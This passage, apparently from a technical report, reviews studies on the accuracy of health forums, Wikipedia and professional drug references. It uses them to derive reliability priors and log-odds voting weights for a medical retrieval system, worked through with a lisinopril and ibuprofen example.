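Bizzotto and colleagues found a similar gap between the two kinds of rate. About a quarter of the 1,534 statements in their sample contained misinformation, but 113 of the 144 threads (78.5%) did. Their definition of misinformation was very broad. More than half of the cases were what they call context misinformation, as when a member without the necessary knowledge suggests that someone else has symptoms of an anxiety disorder. Only 118 statements (7.7%) were content misinformation, meaning claims that are false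 for lack of scientific evidence.

A forum's measured error rate can depend as much on which messages are in the denominator as on how errors are defined. *Assessment of information quality in the largest Danish Facebook group* (2025) classified 7,515 comments in a group on asthma, allergies and eczema, and judged 11% useful, 12% misleading and 77% neither. But of the 1,698 comments that urged readers to change their behavior, 52% were inaccurate. The 52% figure is more relevant to a retrieval system, because a search for advice should skip most of the comments that offer only thanks or sympathy. The choice of denominator also helps explain the very low error rate on the breast cancer list, where Esquivel and colleagues divided by all messages and did not count anything phrased as an opinion or a question as an error.

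In *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues (2023) took 300 posts with photographs from two Reddit skin forums. For each post, they looked only at the most upvoted comment that offered a diagnosis. In 31% of cases, that comment named a condition that none of three dermatologists named.

The 31% figure is not an error rate, because many posts had no agreed diagnosis to check the comment against. The dermatologists, who worked from the same photographs and descriptions, all gave the same diagnosis for only 52.3% of the posts. The test was also lenient. When the dermatologists disagreed, a comment could match any of two or three diagnoses. The dermatologists could also see the comment while making their own diagnosis, which may have drawn them toward it.

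| Study | Unit counted | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Esquivel and colleagues | All messages | 0.2% false or misleading |
| Van Berkel and colleagues | Posts giving information on medicines | 2.5% incorrect, 15% disputable |
| Kamiński and colleagues | All replies | 4.4% harmful |
| Kamiński and colleagues | Answered threads | 7.4% with a harmful reply (26.4% where the poster described an alarm symptom) |
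| Farrell | Pieces of advice, two forums | 16.2% and 6.3% contradicted by references |
| *Assessment of information quality in the largest Danish Facebook group* | All comments | 12% misleading |
| Knoepke and colleagues | Pieces of medical advice | 24% inappropriate for most patients |
| Bizzotto and colleagues | All statements | 26.1% with misinformation |
| Bizzotto and colleagues | Threads | 78.5% with misinformation |
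| Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues | Top comment offering a diagnosis | 31% matched none of three dermatologists |

An average of the last column would be meaningless. A system that retrieves single replies needs a rate per piece of advice, and one that retrieves whole threads also needs the share of threads that contain something dangerous.

### Votes

Forum replies vary so much that a designer might hope to use votes to pick out the good ones. Reddit, which AI systems cite often, sorts replies partly by upvotes minus downvotes. *Quality and Misinformation About Health Conditions in Online Peer Support Groups* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes voting as a way to move good advice up a thread and poor advice down. Sager, Kashyap and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Responding to Health Misinformation on Reddit Dermatology Forums*, warn that a popular but inaccurate opinion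 could become the first comment people see. Both claims are plausible, but neither is a measured result.

None of the studies in the table compared the accuracy of high-scoring and low-scoring replies from the same threads, which would be needed to tell whether votes track accuracy. The closest evidence is from Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues, whose dermatologists gave the top diagnostic comments an average of 3.28 out of 5 for accuracy. A top score doesn't guarantee accuracy, but the lower-scoring comments may have been even less accurate.

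Votes are also scarce. In *Exploring the Use of Social Media for Medical Problem Solving*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that posts on the Reddit forum r/medical_advice had an average score of 2 from its start in 2011 to March 2023. If replies score about as low, one or two voters can decide which reply appears first. Presentation also seems to affect votes, since posts with a video scored 4.5 on average, compared with 1.6 for posts without images or video. There is no good basis yet for weighting replies by their votes.

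### Verified clinicians and moderators

To get a professional tag on r/medical_advice, users upload a photograph of their work badge next to their handwritten username. Tagged professionals wrote about 10% of the 528,383 comments that Zhao and colleagues analyzed. Nurses wrote more than half of the tagged comments, physicians a fifth and students 12%, so physicians wrote about 2% of all comments. A system that treated every tagged comment as a physician's would be wrong about most of them.

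Even a physician's tag may not be a reliable sign of a good reply. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, collected 50 recent questions from another Reddit forum, r/AskDocs, and the most upvoted physician-tagged reply to each. Four medical practitioners rated the replies on ten qualities, including accuracy, safety, completeness, empathy and references. On nine of the ten, at least 45% of the ratings were negative. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, answered the same questions and got significantly better ratings on everything except references.

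The researchers designed the rubric for AI answers, and its marks for completeness and empathy put a volunteer physician who writes two correct sentences at a disadvantage. They did not check anyone's credentials themselves, and they caution against treating the results as a benchmark of physicians. They also did not rate untagged replies, so the study can't show whether tagged replies are more accurate than untagged ones.

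In the study by Bizzotto and colleagues, 21.0% of statements in the expert-run group contained misinformation, compared with 32.4% in the patient-run group. The study had only one group of each kind, so something other than the moderators could explain the difference. The moderators' own statements were about as accurate as everyone else's, with 24.6% (15 of 61) containing misinformation, compared with 26.2% for ordinary members. Moderators did correct people more often, in 18% of their statements compared with 4.9% for members. If this holds elsewhere, expert moderation is a reason to trust the whole group a bit more, but not to give extra weight to what a moderator writes.

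### How quickly members correct errors

The most favorable evidence on corrections comes from the breast cancer list, which had about 500 members and no moderator. Esquivel and colleagues read all 4,600 messages from January to April 2005 and confirmed ten as false or misleading. Other members corrected seven of the ten, all within about nine hours and after an average of 4 hours and 33 minutes. Three of the six people who made these corrections had posted false statements themselves. Those who made or corrected errors were among the most active people on the list. A system that scored accounts by total errors rather than errors per message would therefore penalize some of the list's most useful contributors.

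Ten errors are too few to establish a correction rate. One general practitioner did the first screening alone, so the other two reviewers never saw any errors the first had missed. Dhatariya (2006), in *Policing of information from internet breast cancer list*, objected that breast cancer is common and widely discussed, while much ignorance remains about rarer conditions. Dhatariya's evidence was personal experience, but the Dutch ALS thread is consistent with the objection.

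Corrections were much less common in the Italian Facebook groups, where 84 of the 113 threads with misinformation had no correction. The group with expert moderators corrected errors in 19 of 53 such threads (36%), and the other group in 10 of 60 (17%). Moderators may also have deleted some errors, which the researchers could not have seen.

A correction helps only if the system retrieves it along with the error. On the breast cancer list, corrections typically came two messages later, so a system that split threads into single messages could retrieve the error without the correction. Storing each reply with the opening post and any direct responses would keep the alarm symptom and the correction in the same passage, but it would also make passages longer and harder to match to a question.

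### What patients know that references leave out

Accuracy studies test forums on questions that medical references can answer, but many people visit forums for personal experience and practical advice that a drug compendium mostly lacks. Van Berkel and colleagues found that 42% of the 5,532 posts they read shared personal experience. Members asked how others coped at work without medication, or handled their medicines on vacation and at parties. People affected by ALS asked how to adapt a home so that a patient could live independently for longer.

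Regular members also have ways of judging one another that a retrieval system lacks. In *You get to know the people and whether they’re talking sense* (2016), an interview study, a man with type 1 diabetes described comparing each reply with a "pool of collective experience". He might try an idea if four or five people said something similar. A system that retrieves only one reply from the thread can't make that comparison.

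Accounts of personal experience need a different test from medical claims. *Information Sharing in Neurosurgery Topics Among Pediatric Patients and Loved Ones* (2024) reports no obvious misinformation in the Reddit threads it covers. Commenters often answered from their own perspective and noted that other people's experience might differ. A statement like "I was dizzy for two weeks" can be true but still be a poor guide for other people. In *The quality and scope of health information on online drug platforms* (2026), four psychiatrists rated 25 posts from a Polish-language drug forum, scoring authenticity and personal experience separately from agreement with medical evidence. The posts averaged 35.67 overall on a scale from 13 to 65, slightly below the midpoint.

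A retrieval system could reasonably give a forum thread a high weight when a patient asks what living with a treatment is like, and a low weight when the patient asks whether two drugs are safe together. Someone who posts that they have taken lisinopril and ibuprofen for years and feel fine may well be telling the truth, but feeling fine is no substitute for the kidney checks that the label recommends.

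## How accurate professional references are, and where they disagree

Many studies of Wikipedia and health forums used professional references as the answer key. Researchers who tested the references themselves found few plainly wrong statements but many gaps, and much disagreement about which drug combinations are dangerous.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

In *Clinical decision support tools*, Clauson, Marsh and colleagues (2007) looked up 158 questions in seven online drug databases. They took the correct answers from the research literature and from standards such as the official package insert. The four best databases, all sold by subscription, had correct answers to between 81.0% and 86.7% of the questions. The weakest, a free version of Epocrates, had correct answers to 53.2%.

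These percentages work out to 818 correct answers across all seven databases, and the researchers found three wrong ones. About 0.4% of the answers were therefore wrong, close to the 0.3% error rate for drug articles in German Wikipedia. About a quarter of the lookups found no answer. As in most of the Wikipedia studies, the researchers would have missed errors outside the questions they asked.

All three wrong answers were about doses. RxList, a free site, gave 100 mg of potassium iodide for a six-year-old in a radiation emergency, instead of the correct 65 mg. It also gave too low a dose of ibuprofen for a small child. The third answer came from the subscription database Clinical Pharmacology, which advised starting paroxetine for generalized anxiety at 10 mg a day and aiming for 40 mg. Under the researchers' standard, the dose is 20 mg from the start, and there is too little evidence that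 higher doses work better. Counting this answer as an error assumes that the standard was right and that the database's editors had no good reason to depart from it.

Clinical Pharmacology had the highest overall score. Its producer later helped pay to publish the study, though the results were already public. *Ability of online drug databases to assist in clinical decision-making* reports that three databases, including Micromedex, gave no wrong answers in a separate test on infectious diseases.

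### Drug interactions

Compendia disagree much more about drug interactions. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) used Micromedex, Lexicomp and the free site Drugs.com to check 130 prescriptions for patients on blood thinners at a hospital in the United Arab Emirates. The three references together listed 1,143 interacting pairs of drugs. Only 107 (9.4%) appeared in all three, and 799 (69.9%) appeared in just one.

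The references gave the same severity for 39 of the 107 shared pairs. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.16. Some of the differences would change what a patient is told:

| Drugs | Micromedex | Lexicomp | Drugs.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atorvastatin and dabigatran | Major, avoid | Minor, no action | Minor, no action |
| Amiodarone and clopidogrel | Major, avoid | Minor, no action | Moderate, monitor |
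| Diclofenac and rivaroxaban | Major, monitor | Minor, monitor | Moderate, monitor |
| Carbamazepine and rivaroxaban | Major, avoid | Major, avoid | Major, avoid |

For diclofenac and rivaroxaban, the references give three different severities but the same advice. Micromedex generally uses higher grades. It marks 65 of the 107 pairs as major, while Drugs.com marks 24 and Lexicomp 17. The grades may also measure different things. *Countrywide prevalence of critical drug interactions in Hungarian outpatients* notes that compendia now tend to grade interactions more by how manageable they are than by how bad the outcome could be. Shareef and colleagues had to translate each reference's terms into common categories, which may have added some disagreement.

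In *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources*, Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues (2022) compared the whole databases of the British National Formulary, the French medicines agency's Thesaurus, and Micromedex, which is widely used in the United States. Of 121,351 interacting drug pairs, only 5.7% appeared in all three. The overlap rose to 15.6% when they counted only drugs that all three references cover. Interactions rated critical were more likely to appear in several references, so much of the disagreement concerns less serious ones. Kontsioti and colleagues suggest that commercial publishers may list too many interactions because they fear being sued over an omission.

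Some of the differences affect patients like the one asking about ibuprofen. The BNF and Micromedex give the combination of NSAIDs and thiazide diuretics high severity ratings because of the risk of acute kidney failure, while the Thesaurus puts it on the second-lowest of its four levels. *Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity and Dose Adjustment Recommendations* compares four references on 218 hospital drugs. Micromedex's DRUGDEX listed 61.5% of the drugs as toxic to the kidneys, and Medscape listed 31.7%. NSAIDs were among the drugs that the references often failed to list as toxic.

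A retrieval system with access to only one compendium therefore can't treat a missing interaction as evidence that a combination is safe. A listed interaction is weak evidence of serious danger if no other reference includes it. Hunter and colleagues could not confirm some of Lexicomp's listed side effects in the literature, which is further reason for caution about a listing found in only one reference.

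### When the comparator is wrong

If the references disagree this much, some of them must be poor answer keys for judging other sources. Suppose a source and its comparator are each right 95% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. On yes-or-no questions, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

Suppose a source and the comparator it is checked against are each 95% accurate and make errors independently. If there are many possible wrong answers, the two will rarely give the same one, so they will agree about 90.25% of the time. A study that treats the comparator as correct will then report that the source is about 90% accurate, which overstates its error rate by nearly a factor of two. Even a perfect source would score only 95%, because the study would count the comparator's mistakes against it.

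A researcher who knows the comparator's accuracy, c, can correct for this. For yes-or-no questions with a measured agreement of A, the source's accuracy is:

a = (A + c − 1) / (2c − 1)

With A = 0.905 and c = 0.95, this gives the true figure of 0.95. The correction works only if the errors are independent, but professional references often draw on the same labels, trials and experts. If two sources repeat the same mistake, the study counts it as a correct answer.

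Let e be the error rate of each source and s the share of all questions on which both are wrong. On yes-or-no questions:

agreement = 1 − 2(e − s)

The table shows what happens to two sources that are both 95% accurate as more of their errors coincide.

| Errors in common | Both right | Both wrong | Source's apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only by chance | 90.25% | 0.25% | 90.5% |
| Half | 92.5% | 2.5% | 95% |
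| Four in five | 94% | 4% | 98% |
| All | 95% | 5% | 100% |

When half of the errors coincide, the two distortions cancel out and the study's figure happens to be right. When more than half coincide, the source looks more accurate than it is. A researcher can't tell from the agreement rate alone which row applies.

References could share errors if one takes information from another. According to *Potential drug–drug interactions of frequently prescribed medications in long COVID*, Drugs.com draws on several other databases, including Micromedex. A mistake in Micromedex could therefore appear in both, and a comparison of the two would miss it. It is unclear how often this happens. In the data from Shareef and colleagues, Micromedex and Drugs.com shared only 46 interactions that Lexicomp lacked, the smallest such overlap between any two of the references. References could also share errors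 by copying from the official label, and a study that compares references against the label will favor those that follow it closely.

Using the majority view as the comparator causes a different problem, because it can reward a reference for leaving information out. Rothgeb, Beckett and Daoud (2022), in *Off-label use information in electronic drug information resources*, collected 584 off-label uses (uses that the FDA has not approved) of 50 common drugs from six references. Micromedex's in-depth database listed 67% of the uses, and Facts and Comparisons Off-Label listed 6%. When the researchers scored each reference by how often it matched the majority in listing or omitting a use, the order reversed, with Facts and Comparisons first at 89% and Micromedex's in-depth database last at 48%. Most references omitted most of the uses, so a reference could score well by omitting them too.

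Rothgeb and colleagues also checked whether each reference gave the most common dose for a sample of these uses, and report matches of between 37% and 82%. The lowest figure is for the American Hospital Formulary Service's reference, which matched on 10 of 27 uses. But it gave a dose for only 16 of the 27, and the published figure counts the missing doses as disagreements. Leaving those out raises its score to 63%, still the lowest of the five references scored.

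### How fast references take up new evidence

Clinical summary services such as UpToDate and DynaMed publish articles on medical conditions and revise them as research appears. In *Speed of updating online evidence based point of care summaries*, Banzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2011) followed five of these services to see when they cited important new systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies. After nine months, DynaMed had cited 87% of the reviews, while each of the others had cited fewer than half. At any given time, EBM Guidelines was about a fifth as likely as DynaMed to add a review it had not yet cited, and Clinical Evidence was only 3% as likely.

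These results are too old to rank the services today. A service can also cite a review without using it well, and Banzi and colleagues caution that services that update faster may not use the evidence better.

Systematic reviews also go out of date. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* examines pregnancy and childbirth reviews from Cochrane, an organization that produces systematic reviews. Cochrane recommended updating them within two years, but the median time to the first update was 3.3 years. Of 101 updated reviews, 76 added new trials and 54 of those had changes in their numerical results, but only two had major changes that altered the conclusions.

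A retrieval system that sharply cut the weight of every review older than two years would therefore penalize many whose conclusions still held. This evidence comes from one field and doesn't extend to drug safety, where a single new warning can make a page dangerous. For drug questions, checking whether the label has changed since the page's last revision would be safer than applying the same age penalty to everything.

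### Payments to authors

Many of the physicians who write and edit these services receive money from drug and device companies. *Examination of Potential Industry Conflicts of Interest and Disclosures by Contributors* (VanDeMark, Woloszyn and colleagues, 2022) covers 179 US physicians who had contributed to 84 UpToDate and DynaMed articles on leading causes of death. According to a federal database, companies paid them a combined $77.7 million from 2013 to 2018. Ten UpToDate contributors received $56.1 million of that.

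Of the contributors who reported nothing to disclose, 44 of 76 at UpToDate (57.9%) and 35 of 42 at DynaMed (83.3%) had payments on record. The payments were usually small, with medians of $3,608 at UpToDate and $1,403 at DynaMed, and some may have been unrelated to the article's subject. VanDeMark and colleagues looked more closely at the seven contributors who had disclosed nothing but were among the ten best paid at either service. One had received $4,695 from the maker of a product that the contributor's article mentioned by brand name.

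The study didn't test whether payments had changed what anyone wrote, so it gives no basis for lowering a service's reliability prior by a particular amount. But it is a reason to check claims about a company's product against a source whose authors the company hasn't paid. Payments could also cause shared errors if the same company pays people who write for several references.

### Contradictory journal abstracts

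A retrieval system that skips the references and searches journal articles directly must deal with conflicting studies itself. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *When Evidence Contradicts*, tested this with official Australian leaflets on 1,476 medicines. They turned six standard headings into questions for each medicine, such as what to know before taking it, and used the leaflet's text as the correct answer. For each question, they collected up to 20 abstracts published between 1975 and 2025 from PubMed, a database of medical research, and used a classifier to score how strongly the abstracts contradicted one another.

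Five models answered each question from five abstracts. These were the abstracts that ranked highest on a score combining relevance, variety and recency in one condition, the most contradictory abstracts in another, and the least contradictory in the third. The main measure was ROUGE-1, the word overlap between the answer and the leaflet.

Javadi and colleagues report that contradictory abstracts lowered this score by an average of 18.2% compared with the highest-ranked ones. Their published scores for the five models imply a drop of only about 13%, from an average of 0.131 to 0.114. Contradiction probably doesn't explain most of that drop, because the least contradictory abstracts also scored only 0.118. Both the most and least contradictory sets were chosen without regard to how well the abstracts fit the question, so comparing those two sets is the fairest test of contradiction. Their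 scores differ by about 4%.

Word overlap is also a poor measure of accuracy. "This drug is safe in pregnancy" and "this drug is not safe in pregnancy" differ by only one word. The models were small, and newer ones perform better. Contradictory abstracts made these models' answers slightly less like the leaflets, but the study does not show how often the abstracts made the answers wrong.

The study also can't show how much harm outdated abstracts do, because no condition compared old abstracts with new ones. The researchers found more contradictions among abstracts published since the early 2000s, which they attribute to the growth of research and the overturning of earlier consensus. The scoring method could explain some of this increase. It scores any two abstracts by their most contradictory pair of sentences, so longer abstracts have more chances to score high.

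### When both answers may be right

Sometimes professional references contradict each other without either being wrong. Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026), in *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, collected 102 patient handbooks from 23 US transplant centers and 1,115 questions from patient forums, medical organizations and other public sources. A language model answered each question using only one handbook at a time. The same model then compared the answers in pairs, judging whether they gave the same advice, added compatible details, differed in substance or directly contradicted each other.

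The first paper counts 5.7 million comparisons, more than its design allows. The follow-up, Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026), in *Auditing Institutional Heterogeneity for Generative AI in Patient Education*, gives the correct number as 1,772,261. In 91.1% of these pairs, at least one handbook had no answer. The other 156,876 pairs divided as follows:

| Relationship between the answers | Share of pairs |
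|---|---|
| Compatible, with different details | 57.3% |
| Same advice | 22.9% |
| Different advice | 19.8% |
| Direct contradiction | 0.06% (87 pairs) |

The figure for different advice is uncertain. The model had trouble separating different advice from different details, and so did two human annotators, who gave the same label to only 73% of a sample of 200 pairs. When the researchers asked the model to choose a label before explaining the difference, it marked 45 of the 200 pairs as different or contradictory, down from 80. Mistakes in retrieval or in writing the answers could also have created differences that aren't in the handbooks.

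On some subjects, handbooks disagreed more often than they agreed. One question was how to handle dental care after a transplant. Among the 26 handbooks for heart patients, there were 97 pairs in which both handbooks answered it, and 52 of those pairs gave different advice. The timing of pregnancy after a transplant produced more differences than any other subject.

Transplant handbooks may differ because their patients do. One kidney handbook calls for weekly blood tests in the first month and monthly tests after that, while a lung handbook calls for tests every Monday and Thursday for 12 weeks. Both schedules could be right, since the organs need different monitoring. Centers may also disagree about how cautious to be. One allows exercise six weeks after a transplant, while another waits eight to twelve. A study that judged answers against one center's handbook would count the other's advice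 as an error.

National references can differ for similar reasons, because countries license different drugs and set different thresholds for a warning. But a difference can also be a mistake. In 2019 the French Thesaurus gave the combination of the antidepressant paroxetine and the painkiller tramadol its lowest severity level, while the BNF and Micromedex rated it as serious. Kontsioti and colleagues note that the Thesaurus's 2020 edition upgraded the combination to "not recommended". The earlier rating was therefore probably too low, rather than suited to French patients.

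A system can tell the two apart by checking whether the sources still disagree about a specific patient. The blood-test schedules stop conflicting once the system knows which organ the patient received. The three compendia still give conflicting advice on atorvastatin and dabigatran for the same prescription, so at least one of them is probably too cautious or not cautious enough.

No single weight can be right for differences that depend on the patient. Suppose a center's handbook gives suitable advice to 95% of its own patients but only 70% of patients elsewhere. If half of the people using a retrieval system come from that center, the handbook's average reliability is 82.5%, which is too low for its own patients and too high for the others. The system would need to set the weight according to where the patient is being treated, which organ they received and how long ago. If those details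 are missing, it can ask for them, or give both answers and explain which patients each one is for.

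## Setting reliability priors from accuracy studies

An accuracy study reports how many of a source's statements the researchers checked and how many were correct. The designer of a retrieval system should first correct these counts for mistakes in the reference the researchers checked against, if its error rate is known. To turn the counts into a reliability prior, the designer then has to decide which source and which questions they describe, allow for small samples and old data, and treat dangerous errors separately.

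### Choosing what to rate

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) had to choose what unit to rate across the web. They estimated the accuracy of web pages from 2.8 billion facts that programs at Google had extracted from them. Ideally they would have rated each page separately, or even each kind of fact on each page. But more than a billion pages had yielded only one fact each, which is far too little to judge a page by.

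"Knowledge-Based Trust" (Dong et al., 2015) arranges sources in a hierarchy, from a website down to one kind of fact on that website and then to a single page. When a source has too few facts to estimate its accuracy, it is merged with its neighbors into the level above. For example, if a website gives two birth dates, two birthplaces and two genders, the three groups merge into one source with six facts.

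A medical system can use a similar grid, with a cell for each combination of source and kind of question. One number per website would hide large differences. Wikipedia covers what a drug is for quite well but deliberately leaves out doses. A forum thread can be the best source on living with a treatment but a poor one on whether two drugs are safe together.

Filling the grid soon takes a lot of work. Twenty sources and four kinds of question (dose, interaction, diagnosis and lived experience) make 80 cells, and checking 60 statements in each would take 4,800 checks. Most designers will have to merge cells. The hierarchy used by Dong and colleagues would pool a forum's few statements about interactions with its statements on everything else. Pooling interaction statements from several forums may be better, because accuracy on forums varies so much by subject.

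Familiar labels can also be too broad. "Peer-reviewed" covers both a report on one patient and a review of fifty trials. Wiki Education's *Poor medical sources*, a guide for Wikipedia editors, advises against using nearly all medical journal papers except reviews. Wikipedia's guideline *Identifying reliable sources (medicine)* likewise prefers reviews, standard textbooks and the guidelines of national or international expert bodies. A single study and a review therefore belong in different categories, even if the same journal published both.

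A source's reliability can also change over time. Wikipedia's editors rate the technology site CNET separately for three periods, because its standards fell after a change of owner and again when it began publishing AI-generated articles.

### From checked statements to a probability

The share of a source's checked statements that were correct is a poor estimate of its accuracy when the sample is small. A source with 6 correct statements out of 6 would get a prior of 1.00 and rank above one with 57 out of 60, although the second has a much longer record.

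The beta-binomial estimate fixes this by combining the counts with a starting belief about sources of that type. The starting belief is a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of the source's accuracy p, with a height proportional to:

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

If a source is right with probability p, the chance of finding k correct statements among m is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(m−k). Multiplying the two expressions adds the exponents, so the result is another Beta distribution, with α + k in place of α and β + m − k in place of β. Its average is the new estimate:

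p = (α + k) / (α + β + m)

The two starting numbers therefore act like imaginary checks made beforehand. Beta(8,2) stands for eight correct statements and two wrong ones, an average of 0.80. For the two sources above, it gives:

57 of 60 correct: (8 + 57) / (10 + 60) = 65/70 ≈ 0.93

6 of 6 correct: (8 + 6) / (10 + 6) = 14/16 = 0.875

The source with the longer record now ranks higher. Its estimate is also more certain, with a standard deviation of 0.03 compared with 0.08 for the other.

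The starting belief should come from the wider group that the cell belongs to. If drug references in general are right 80% of the time, α/(α + β) should be 0.8. The total α + β sets how strongly the starting belief resists new data, and it should depend on how much sources in the group differ. For an average accuracy of μ and a variance of v between sources:

α + β = μ(1 − μ)/v − 1

If the sources' accuracy averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the prior's two parameters sum to about 10, which gives Beta(8,2). If the sources were much more alike, the designer might use Beta(80,20), and the estimated accuracy of the source with 57 correct out of 60 would then be only 137/160, or 0.86.

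The formula treats each statement as a separate piece of evidence. Sixty statements from five articles provide less evidence than sixty from sixty articles, because one careless editor may have introduced several errors into the same article. A cautious designer can scale down both counts to allow for this.

A formula cannot correct a prior that rests on a doubtful definition of an error. In Farrell's study of the parenting forum BabyCenter, the references supported 40 pieces of advice, contradicted 12 and did not settle 17. Starting from Beta(8,2), the estimated reliability is 48/62, or 0.77, if the unsettled advice is left out, and 48/79, or 0.61, if it is counted as wrong. This difference is much larger than the one between the two sources above, and the choice between the two figures depends entirely on how the system should treat an untested remedy.

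### Old studies and severe errors

An old accuracy study is weaker evidence about a source today, but its age doesn't show that the source has gotten worse. The discount should therefore shrink the counts and leave the percentage alone. One way is to choose a half-life, here five years, and multiply both counts by:

0.5^(age / 5)

If the 57 correct statements out of 60 came from a study of text collected in 2013, the factor in 2026 would be about 0.16, and the study would count as 9.4 correct out of 9.9. The estimate would fall from 0.93 to 17.4/19.9, or 0.87, and would move back toward the starting belief of 0.80 as the study aged further. The half-life is a judgment, but it should be short for pages that people edit constantly and longer for a reference with a stable staff and method.

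The age of a retrieved document needs separate treatment. *M-Eval* (2025), a system for checking medical answers against journal articles, scores articles by type, with 7 points for a systematic review and 6 for a clinical trial. The newest article gets 1 extra point, equal to the gap between a trial and a review, and the second newest gets 0.8. Bâra and Oprea (2026), in *Too much evidence, too little time*, multiply the relevance score of papers from the last five years by 1.15, and keep the bonus small so that a new paper doesn't displace a landmark trial. Both rules reward a recent paper even if the label of the drug it covers has changed since publication.

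Severe errors should have their own count. Suppose source A is wrong 5% of the time, always about trivia such as a tablet's color, and source B is wrong 3% of the time, always about doses. If a dose error does 100 times as much harm, the expected harm per statement is:

Source A: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

Source B: 0.03 × 100 = 3

B is more accurate but 60 times as dangerous. The example is more realistic than it looks, because all three wrong answers that Clauson and colleagues found in drug databases were about doses.

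Severe errors are usually rare, so a study may find none even if the source contains many. If 60 checked statements contain no severe error, the true rate could still be nearly 5%, because a source with that rate would pass this test about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 statements with no severe error. Few published studies check that many for any one kind of question. Until larger studies are done, a system can require a second source for every dose, however high the first source's prior is.

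### From a probability to a vote

When sources disagree on a yes-or-no question, Bayes' rule gives the weight each answer should have, provided the sources err independently and yes and no were equally likely beforehand.

A source that is right with probability p will say yes with probability p if the true answer is yes, and with probability 1 − p if it is no. Its yes therefore multiplies the odds in favor of yes by p/(1 − p), and its no divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each source adds or subtracts a fixed weight:

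w = ln(p / (1 − p))

Each source's weight is the log-odds that it is right, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its accuracy, and the answer with the larger total weight wins. A source that is right 90% of the time gets ln 9, or 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets ln 1.5, or 0.41. It therefore takes six agreeing 60% sources, with a total weight of 2.43, to outweigh one 90% source, since five total only 2.03.

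Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions. The proof compares opposite cases. When one strong source disagrees with five weak ones, either the strong source is right and all five are wrong, or the reverse:

Strong source right: 0.9 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.0092

Five weak sources right: 0.1 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.0078

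Both cases give the system the same split of votes, so its best option is to pick the more probable one. Log-odds weights do this for every possible split. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) proves the result with the same kind of pairing.

When a strong source disagrees with five weak ones, the strong source is right only 54% of the time. If a sixth weak source joins the other side, that side is right 56% of the time. A system should treat both cases as unsettled, because if it reported only the likelier answer, a single extra forum post would switch it from one confident answer to the opposite.

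A simpler weight, p − ½, is nearly proportional to the log-odds weight when p is close to ½, but it undervalues very accurate sources. It would give the strong source 0.4 and each weak source 0.1, so five weak sources would outvote the strong one when they should lose. Hwang and colleagues' weight, Nw − 1, has the same linear form when N is 2.

The log-odds weight in turn is very sensitive to errors in p near 1. If a designer used raw percentages, the source with 6 correct statements out of 6 would get an infinite weight and outvote everyone. Berend and Kontorovich show that when p has a Beta distribution, the best weight is:

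w = ln((α + k) / (β + m − k))

This is the log-odds of the beta-binomial estimate, so the two halves of the procedure are consistent. With a Beta(8,2) prior, the source with 57 of 60 correct gets ln(65/5), or 2.56, and the source with 6 of 6 correct gets ln(14/2), or 1.95.

Berend and Kontorovich also simulated votes by five experts whose accuracy was unknown and could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Log-odds weights based on raw percentages beat the simpler weights, p − ½, only after about 60 checks per expert. The Beta-based weights did better than both, as expected, because the starting belief matched how the simulation chose the experts. A designer with only a dozen checks per source should probably avoid weights based on raw percentages.

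For questions with more than two possible answers, Dong and colleagues give each source the weight ln(np/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the source is right and n is the number of possible wrong answers. If n is 10, a source that is right 60% of the time gets 2.71 and one that is right 90% of the time gets 4.50, so two of the weaker sources outvote the stronger one when they agree. On a yes-or-no question, it takes six. Two sources that err independently will rarely give the same wrong dose, so their agreement is strong evidence. But the formula assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, and some dose errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, are much more common than others.

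### The lisinopril question

For the patient taking lisinopril, the yes-or-no question could be whether adding ibuprofen calls for any precautions. The priors below are invented for illustration.

| Source | Answer | Prior | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official label | Yes | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| Compendium entry | Yes | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Wikipedia article | Yes | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Forum thread | No | 0.60 | 0.41 |

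The total for yes exceeds the total for no by 8.63, which means odds of about 5,600 to 1. Those odds are far too high, because the compendium and Wikipedia may both have taken the warning from the label. If all three amount to one source with a prior of 0.98, the odds fall to about 33 to 1. The answer is still yes, but the system's stated confidence drops from 99.98% to 97%.

Dependence between sources can also reverse the answer. Suppose the search had returned only the Wikipedia article and six forum threads in which people say ibuprofen is fine. The threads would outweigh the article by 2.43 to 2.20. But they may all repeat the same folk belief, and the retriever may have chosen them because they share an assumption in the patient's question. Counting all threads from one forum as a single source would reduce their total to 0.41. This is crude, but less dangerous than treating them as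 six independent sources.

If yes and no are not equally likely before any source is consulted, the system should also add the prior log-odds of yes. Two drugs picked at random probably need no special precautions, so the total for a question about whether they do would start below zero.

This weight should not include completeness. The Wikipedia passage contains two of the five needed facts, so its completeness is 0.4. Multiplying its prior of 0.90 by 0.4 would give 0.36, which is a log-odds weight of −0.58. Because that weight is negative, the passage's accurate warning about the kidneys would count as evidence that no precautions were needed.

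Completeness should instead determine whether the system keeps searching. Three needed facts are still missing after the Wikipedia passage, so the system should continue, and it can use expected completeness to choose where to look next. Trying the compendium before a second encyclopedia makes sense, even if both are equally accurate.

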